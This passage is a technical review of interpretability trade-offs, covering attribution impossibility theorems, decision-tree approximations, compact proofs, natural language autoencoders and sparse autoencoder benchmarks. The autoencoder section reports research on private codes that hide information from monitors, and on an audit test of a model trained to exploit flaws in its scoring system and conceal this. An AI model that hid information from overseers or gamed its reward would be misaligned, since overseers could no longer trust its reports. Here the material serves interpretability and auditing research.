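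- An explanation is interpretable if it belongs to a class of readable functions chosen in advance, such as weighted sums.
- It is efficient if it gives the model's exact output for the case it explains.
- A method is consistent if it gives the same explanation for every case, including cases with some inputs removed.

The proof assumes only that the model is outside the readable class. A consistent method gives one readable function for all cases. If that function were efficient in every case, it would equal the model, so the model would be in the readable class, contradicting the assumption. The proof doesn't use any property of removal and, like Rao's complexity gap, guarantees only one wrong output.

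The size of the conflict depends on the model. Suppose a model gives a refusal score of 1 to applicants with both high debt and a missed payment, and 0 to everyone else. SHAP, a popular method, uses Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For an applicant with both problems, each problem gets 0.5:

| Problems present | Model | SHAP's scores added up | Best single weighted sum |
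| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

SHAP's explanation is exact for this applicant but wrong by 0.5 if one problem is removed. Running SHAP again for an applicant with only high debt gives the right total, 0, but debt now scores 0 instead of 0.5. The weighted sum with the lowest squared error uses the same weights for every applicant, but it is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases. Adding a third term for having both problems makes the sum exact in every case, which removes the conflict in this example.

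Zhang and colleagues also prove a graded version. If different groups of cases have different explanations, the total error plus the total distance of these explanations from their average is at least the error of using the average for every case. In their experiments, methods that allowed slight inconsistency had up to 31.8 times less error than other methods.

An exact total may still not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one input, such as income. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both have:

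- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline cases.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant an approval score of 0.5. Near the applicant's income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Their scores also differ at incomes far from the applicant's, so that both models average 0.3 over the baseline. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

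The theorem extends this to any two kinds of local behaviour. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest probabilities, over all models of each kind, that a test based on the score identifies the kind correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random and ignoring the score achieves equality, so no test can beat guessing for every model. The result assumes that some baseline cases have values of the input outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and the scores are reliable for linear models.

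Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in trained networks, which matters because a worst case over models could be rare in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the scores showed which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the case), sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

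The theorem's impossibility result comes from using one set of scores for questions it wasn't designed to answer, and the user can avoid it by querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 somewhere in an interval of length 0.05. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the interval, so 11 random queries detect it more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten inputs. The resulting explanation might be "a small rise in income makes no difference", which is short, readable and almost certainly true.

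### Shallow trees

For decision trees, the trade-off can disappear almost entirely. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. They fix a set of simple questions the tree may ask and require good accuracy whatever the distribution of cases. For a yes/no model, exactly one of the following is then true:

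- For some distributions, no tree reaches high accuracy, however deep it is.
- Trees can reach any accuracy, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

Suppose a decision tree is used to explain a model that answers "yes" for points inside a circle of radius 1. If the tree can ask only whether a point lies left or right of a vertical line, it can't distinguish points that lie directly above one another, so it can't approximate the model well. If it can use lines at any angle, it can approximate the model to any accuracy, but it needs more questions as more of the data lie near the circle's edge.

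Suppose a model classifies points by whether they lie inside a circle of radius 1, and no data lie outside the circle within 0.1 of its edge. A regular octagon drawn around the circle fits in this gap, so a decision tree can classify every point correctly with eight questions, one per side. If the gap is only 0.01, a polygon with 23 sides is enough. The depth of the tree depends on the width of the gap and doesn't increase with the accuracy required.

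The third possibility holds whenever trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than a coin toss. The proof combines a fixed number of these weak trees by majority vote and stacks them into one tree. The number of trees needed depends on how far each one beats the coin toss, not on the accuracy wanted. The proof also needs a limit on how flexible the simple questions are, because without one the depth may grow with the logarithm of 1/error. With that limit, simple questions can't produce an intermediate case, where the required depth grows without bound as the accuracy increases.

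However, a constant depth can still be too large to be useful. Any model with 20 yes/no inputs is in the third group, because a tree can test all 20, as in the example of the odd number of problems. A loan officer could follow one applicant through 20 questions but couldn't take in a million end points. Bressan and colleagues also prove that a suitable tree exists but don't show how to find it, and different distributions or accuracies may need different trees.

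### Proofs as explanations

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this idea to test explanations. They trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They examined the weights and worked out that the networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most.

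They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each giving a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. They measured length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
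| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of how two parts combine | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and loosens the bound by 25 points. Each bound is proved, but the trade-off between length and tightness is a pattern across the proofs these researchers found. Nobody has proved that a short proof can't give a tight bound, and the last two rows show how much a better argument can tighten the bound without lengthening the proof.

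Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length. Some short proofs replace the network's table of attention scores with a simplified one. These proofs tended to give tighter guarantees for networks whose real table was closer to the simplified one, which suggests that a more faithful explanation supports a better proof. The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no known pattern. A proof has to cover the worst way these errors could combine, which can make the guarantee worthless even when their actual effect is tiny.

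That obstacle remains for larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive such a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by several layers of a network. Each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer and add its own. The resulting bounds are meaningful within a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from interactions between features, so the researchers trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. This raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but concentrating the input further increased that error.

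Other recent work proves more limited statements about larger models or parts of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for small subnetworks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that statements about a transformer's attention hold under all small changes to an input.

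Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far a sparse autoencoder's output can be from the activation it reconstructs when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 to take this bound into account reduced the bound by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9. Since both fell, the original training had evidently not reached the best possible trade-off, as with Lee and colleagues' translation models. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

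The following table lists what stands for each quality in the main results:

| Result | Faithfulness | Compactness | Comprehensibility | What is proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macdonald and colleagues | Score barely changes when other inputs are random | Number of inputs | Being a list of inputs | Finding a nearly shortest list is infeasible in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exact output in every case | Not measured separately | Belonging to a readable class | One explanation for all cases errs somewhere if the model is outside the class |
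| Bilodeau and colleagues | Revealing the effect of a small change | One score per input | Being a set of scores | Complete and linear scores can't beat guessing for every model in a rich class |
| Bressan and colleagues | Share of cases classified correctly | Depth of the tree | Simple questions in a tree | Any accuracy at a fixed depth, no general limit on depth, or no accurate tree |
| Gross and colleagues | Tightness of the guarantee | Operations needed to check the proof | No direct measure | Each accuracy guarantee, but not the trade-off |

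## Do text explanations stay readable when they are trained to be faithful?

Most of what researchers know about free-text explanations comes from experiments, because free text lacks the fixed form that lets theorems deal with lists of inputs and decision trees. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a good test case because its training requires one text to be compact, faithful and readable. The text must be under 500 tokens long, a second model must be able to rebuild the activation from it, and two techniques keep it close to English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

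In a trade-off, one quality gets worse because another gets better. An NLA can score badly on readability or truth without any trade-off, because its training didn't reward them. Even when there is a trade-off, a better training method might improve both qualities, as happened with Lee and colleagues' translation models.

### The training, step by step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an NLA as follows:

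1. They run the model on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through in most of their tests.
2. They make two copies of the model. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the explanation and produces a vector.
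3. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off at a random point. It lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list when given the activation from the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
4. The two copies then train together. The verbaliser writes explanations for a batch of activations. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its error on them, while the verbaliser adjusts its own to make low-error explanations more likely.

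In step 4, the reward for an explanation z of an activation h is roughly

reward = −log ‖h − AR(z)‖² − β KL(AV ‖ AV₀)

AV₀ is the verbaliser as it was after the warm start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of AV₀. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The warm start alone gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

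The length limit is tight. An activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, consists of 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 500-token explanation can carry at most about 8,600 bits, and only if every token is equally likely at every position. English is much more predictable, so a readable explanation carries far less. In principle, an explanation could therefore carry more information if it didn't have to be in English.

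### What keeps the text in English

Without the warm start, the verbaliser's first explanations were nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while FVE went up. This shows that FVE can rise without the text being readable. It doesn't show that readable text scores worse, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report that the garbled runs ended with a higher FVE than the readable ones.

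The KL penalty resembles the requirement that explanations as a group look like human text, but it is stricter because it compares the two versions of the verbaliser on the same activation. If AV₀ describes an activation with a sentence about debt, the trained verbaliser incurs a penalty for switching to an equally fluent sentence about missed payments. But the penalty preserves whatever the warm start taught, whether true or false.

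That is why Zhang and Turner's NLA, which started from implausible explanations, kept producing them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes that experiment and also reports that the method worked better with milder changes to Claude's guesses, such as added irrelevant statements.

Even with both devices, writing quality falls steadily as training continues and FVE rises. At least part of this decline is avoidable. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the logarithm from the reward and got substantially better writing at the same FVE, though training was slower and scores on one group of tests were slightly lower. The original runs had therefore not reached the best combination of readability and reconstruction, and nobody knows how much of the decline would remain in a run that had.

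The same researchers tested whether the explanations carry hidden information in their wording. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Removing claims that contradict each other, or summarising the explanation in two or three sentences, lowered FVE substantially.

An NLA explanation can contain several incompatible guesses. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one explanation gave several different endings for the same line. Such guesses seem to help the reconstructor, perhaps by showing which words the model assigns high probability, so making the text tidier or shorter reduces faithfulness somewhat. The measured drop probably overstates this loss, because the reconstructor was trained only on the original explanations. A fair comparison would retrain it on the rewritten text.

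Copying the input is another way to write fluent text that leads to the right activation, but it only gives readers text they already have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use passages longer than 500 tokens, so the verbaliser can't copy everything, but it sometimes copies whole sentences. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found much more copying in a variant that receives activations from 12 neighbouring positions. That variant's explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Copied text also scores well. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input and no explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this variant.

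### Invented details

For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA explanation named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are common, and that claims about a passage's theme are more often right than names or quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE about doubled, so the invented details are a weakness of the NLA but not a result of its improved reconstruction.

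In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims in an explanation. A language model replaced only one claim at a time with a false alternative, and Dingeto measured how far the reconstruction score fell, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations came from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored 0.84 when unaltered. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. Paraphrasing the whole explanation reduced the score to 0.75, while masking all its content words reduced it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently relies on the general subject matter and hardly on any single detail.

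The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, reconstruction picked it up only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed real dependence as often, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Much of the detail isn't in the activation. A linear probe (a simple decoder fitted to activations) recovered specific facts at a rate of about 6% after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the gist. The warm-start lists contain many specific examples from the text, so the verbaliser has probably learned to invent specifics when the activation contains none.

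Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove false claims by adding a second reward. They trained existing NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B for 50 more steps, during which Claude Opus 4.8 checked claims against the input and several likely continuations. Accuracy improved substantially. The only clear loss was that the explanations less often revealed concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

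Penalising false claims throughout training gave worse results. For example, one input was a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with constant supervision described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but not very informative.

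The trade-off is between truth and detail, not readability. If an activation doesn't show which university is involved, the verbaliser can either guess or leave the name out. Some of the vagueness was avoidable, however. With supervision only in the last 50 steps, a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

### Private codes in practice

To test whether a verbaliser and reconstructor invent their own code, Dingeto used activations with known contents from a small language model trained on 120,000 stories. Each story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation taken after the object but before the activity, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

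Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Here is an explanation that scored 0.94:

| Item | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle, but only later | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead, but only later | shell | 0.00 |

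The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbaliser, the share of code words that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false words therefore had a useful meaning only for the verbaliser and reconstructor that had trained together.

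Writing "market" for "forest" is the same kind of code as the shuffled sentences in the loan example. The true word is just as short and is also English, so the verbaliser should be able to avoid this code without losing any capacity. "Paint" is different because the template requires an activity, but the activation contains no information about one. A truthful verbaliser would waste that word. Since the stories have eight possible activities, using the word as a code could convey up to three extra bits about something else. Truthfulness does reduce capacity somewhat here, but only because the template requires an activity.

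Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrase test is only partial evidence against such codes in larger NLAs. It would expose a code that depends on exact wording or the order of the bullet points. But it could miss a code that depends on meaning, because a careful paraphrase of "market" still means a market, and the reconstructor might decode it the same way.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

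An explanation is useful for oversight if its reader can reject a false account of the model. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, using each model's released NLA. A language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of a conversation, then edited it into up to eight versions with one or two false claims each, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A monitor ranked the accounts after reading the NLA's explanation, the activation or the transcript.

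The monitor's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account. Some true accounts stand out without any evidence, so each monitor also ranked the accounts using evidence from the wrong conversation. Denamganaï reports

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

A language model reading the explanations of Qwen's NLA scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 when it read explanations from the wrong conversation, so its gain is about 12%. In an easier test, the rivals are true accounts of other conversations, and the monitor only has to recognise which conversation the evidence came from. The results for Qwen were:

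| Evidence and monitor | Score against other conversations | Gain against close rivals | The same, true account reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript, language model | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Explanation, language model | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation, the NLA's own reconstructor | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, linear probe | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations are good enough to identify the conversation, but not to tell a true account from a similar false one. Rewording the true account removed nearly all of the reconstructor's gain, so the gain had come mostly from matching phrasing. Gemma's explanations gave the language model a gain of about 25%, which is better but still far below the gain from the transcript.

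These scores are poor, but they don't measure a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, because Denamganaï didn't vary readability. The probe reading the activation directly did little better than the monitors reading text, so some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation, or at least not in a form that a simple probe can use. The monitors were also computer programs used in place of people.

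Private codes don't explain the low scores either. Denamganaï had the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA read the explanations from Qwen's NLA, and it did no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor. When the two reconstructors read the explanations from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's with the original wording, but 18 points less after rewording. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

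A further test used information that the activation did contain. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, and some prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Asking the same question without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A trained linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%. The explanations therefore left out information the activation contained, although we can't tell whether it was hard to express in English or whether describing the hint would have helped reconstruction too little.

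Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a general reason to expect such omissions. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second adds nothing to the score, and a false claim about the activation's purpose could score equally well.

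Their other example is a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovers only Texas from each phrase would score them equally.

One objection is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit theme in an explanation with a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude Opus 4.6's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the words identify a state that affects the output, but leaves open whether the state plays the role the explanation gives it.

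Šekrst and Geld answer a second piece of evidence in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input from explanations and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the passage also hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more because they tend to be closest.

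Šekrst and Geld seem to be right about what a reconstruction score can establish. However, their argument doesn't show that an NLA's claims about a model's reasons are usually false, and an auditor can check such claims by other means. They reply that these checks are hardest for hidden goals and deception, which auditors most want to find.

### What auditors get out of it

NLAs have helped auditors despite the false details. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the explanations well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led them to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

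They also ran a test with a planted problem, in which a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Automated auditors with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA didn't help the auditors find significantly more of the model's individual odd habits.

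Other tests use models trained to hint at a secret word but never state it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs built for the original models, before this training, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the altered models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed an NLA the difference between the altered and original models' activations and recovered the word for most of their test models. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate many false claims if one of them contains the secret word.

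An explanation can even be more useful than the text the model read. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. The explanations make information about the author easier to use without adding any. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information would capture this benefit.

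More training doesn't always increase these benefits. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps each, and every test score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for dating books and for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem. Scores for identifying the blogger's age and whether a misleading hint had caused an answer stayed flat. The explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words and artificially inserted concepts for most of the training.

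Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content which helps reconstruction may push out content which helps auditors, since their explanations were limited to 150 tokens and had little room for both. The best evidence of a trade-off in the NLA experiments is that, under this fixed limit, reconstruction improved while the explanations became less useful to readers in some respects. This result covers only one training objective. It doesn't prove that the most faithful 150-token explanation must serve auditors poorly, and results on several tests went in the opposite direction.

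### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Dingeto tried several ways of making explanations truer without changing the model they describe. One rewarded the verbaliser for claims that reconstruction depends on. The measured dependence rose, but only because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences. Another generated five explanations and had a judge pick the truest, which reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

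The method that worked, called RECAP, trains the model itself so that chosen content is easy to read from its activations. During training, small linear predictors try to recover that content from an activation, and their error counts towards the model's own:

total loss = next-word loss + w × predictors' loss

where w is the weight given to the predictors. The content might be the name, place and object in a story, or which words from a fixed list have just occurred. Afterwards, Dingeto trains a new NLA on the altered model.

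In the story model, the new explanations almost always gave the chosen details correctly, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The model's next-word loss rose by 0.001 nats per token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44% of the context words in the explanations were true, up from 6%.

Pythia's performance fell more when more content had to stay readable. The drop was 0.010 nats per token with 64 words, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.14 to 0.20 nats (about 0.2 to 0.3 bits) with 512 words. This resembles the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its output easy to check. But comparing the two drops overstates the effect of the longer list, because w was ten times as large in the 512-word runs. In another setup, Dingeto kept content readable with a very small w and no measurable drop in performance.

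RECAP also makes tampered explanations easier to detect. If an adversary replaces a true word with the false word that best preserves the reconstruction score, the score drops about 87% less than it would with a random false word, so it is nearly useless as a warning. A probe on the RECAP model's activations still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

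The explanations benefit less than the activations. When the probe found as many of the words as the Pythia explanations contained, about 80% of its answers were right, compared with 44% to 63% for the explanations. Dingeto therefore treats the probe, not the text, as the reliable source. Words outside the chosen list gained no protection. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Content can also be readable in an activation without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation to test this, the model's behaviour barely changed.

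## How large are the trade-offs on automatic measures?

Longer training made NLAs better at reconstruction but made some of their explanations less useful. For other kinds of explanation, researchers have looked for trade-offs more directly, by changing one quality and computing the effect on another. They can test hundreds of explanations this way because no person has to read them. They therefore measure a substitute for comprehensibility, such as the number of active features, the smoothness of an image or how well a language model can use a label.

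### Fewest features or fewest bits?

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths and builds a copy x̂ from them. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers write L0 for the average number of active features. They often treat a low L0 as a sign of an interpretable dictionary, because it leaves a reader with fewer features to look at.

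Taken to its extreme, this preference leads to useless explanations. A large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation, so that one feature is always enough. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising bits instead. If each strength takes B bits and the dictionary has D entries, describing one activation takes at most about

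L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which entry is active. They apply this to GPT-2, whose activations consist of 768 numbers, with B = 7:

| Description of one activation | Active entries | Dictionary entries | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 768 numbers themselves | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 10⁶⁰² | 2,006 |

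The last description is the sparsest, but it takes about 600 bits more than the sparse autoencoder. Picking one of its entries takes 1,999 bits, as many as writing out the 128 tokens, so the single active feature just repeats the text. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this row, but they multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them.) The comparison is rough because the sparse autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance.

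The formula leaves out the bits needed to transmit the dictionary, about 134 million for 25,000 entries of 768 numbers at 7 bits per number. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that a sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its share becomes negligible over a large dataset. That is fair for a machine but not for a person, because by the formula, cutting the active features from 65 to 32 would save bits even if the dictionary had to grow to 100 billion entries, which nobody could label or learn.

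The bit count still catches a common fault called feature splitting, in which a dictionary has many narrow features where a few broad ones would do. Suppose 20% of texts are in French and, independently, 20% are about law. With one feature for each property, an average of 0.40 features are active, and reporting which ones takes 1.44 bits per text. Adding a third feature for French legal texts, used in place of the other two, lowers the average to 0.36 but lengthens the description to 1.51 bits. Minimising L0 always favours the third feature, whereas minimising bits favours it only if the two properties usually occur together. If 18% of texts have both, the third feature shortens the description from 1.44 to 0.96 bits.

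Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the handwritten digits of MNIST, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had features that looked like small fragments and dots. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. These strokes seem the easiest to understand, although the researchers judged this by eye and didn't test it on readers. They also don't claim that every short code is readable. They require that a reader can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, which rules out the sort of compression that makes a file unreadable.

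### Sparsity, reconstruction and automatic labels

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of sparse autoencoders. They trained over 200 of them on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The autoencoders covered seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They measured reconstruction partly by replacing the original activation with the copy x̂ in the model. The score is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well as before, and 0 if it does as badly as with the activation set to zero.

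Automated interpretability replaces the human reader with a language model. The model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which of several new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions.

Having fewer active features often improved this score but made reconstruction worse, which is the expected trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their eight measures. Enlarging the dictionary, however, generally improved both scores. Growing it from 4,000 to 65,000 features adds only four bits per active feature to the description, but there are 16 times as many labels to write and check. Some of the complexity has moved into the dictionary, where neither L0 nor the two scores measure it.

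Larger dictionaries also tended to worsen feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on the rest, because more specific features are active instead. Pressure for sparsity encourages this, since one specific feature can represent what would otherwise take two. The label "starts with S" is short and easy to read but wrong for the exceptions, so sparsity makes explanations less faithful here in a way that reconstruction error doesn't measure.

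One design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, largely avoided this. It learns general and specific features side by side. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but did better on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values. Ayonrinde and colleagues had argued that a related hierarchy saves bits, because there is no need to report whether an animal is a bird when no animal is present. That hierarchy also needs more active features, so choosing the design with the lowest L0 would rule it out.

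Some of the evidence for Matryoshka has since weakened. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the scores in the *SAEBench* software and advises against using two that had favoured Matryoshka. One measures how well deleting a few features removes a bias, such as gender bias, from a classifier of professions. Chanin tested it on artificial activations whose true features were known, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The other score, when calculated by deleting 50 or more features, fell as training went on.

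Automatic scores can detect large differences between sparse autoencoders, but not the small ones researchers usually use to choose between versions. On one standard autoencoder, the automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, and repeating the evaluation with different random choices changed it so little that a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders would be reliable. But when Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the variants from random differences between training runs. Automated interpretability wasn't one of the seven, four of which measured reconstruction. The scores also ranked the variants differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For autoencoders of very different designs, the average was 0.44.

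Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability scores against known features, because artificial activations have no text to describe. But a 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues, which Chanin cites, gives reason to doubt these scores, because random features scored as well as trained sparse autoencoders. A high score means that a description predicts when a feature is active, which can be true even if the feature plays no part in how the model works.

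### Smooth and compact heat maps

A heat map marks the pixels that matter to an image classifier. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel and tends to look like noise. Many popular methods produce smoother maps by, in effect, explaining a smoother function than the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how this smoothing affects faithfulness in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*.

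Their score for graininess is the expected frequency, which is higher when neighbouring parts of the map differ sharply. Their score for unfaithfulness, the gap, is how far a method moves the expected frequency away from that of the raw gradient. They compared two networks trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. One used ReLU, a standard function with a sharp corner at zero, and the other used a rounded version of it. These are averages over 1,000 images, on an arbitrary scale:

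| Method | Graininess, ReLU network | Gap | Graininess, rounded network | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (averages over noisy copies of the image) | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM (enlarges a coarse map from a late layer) | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

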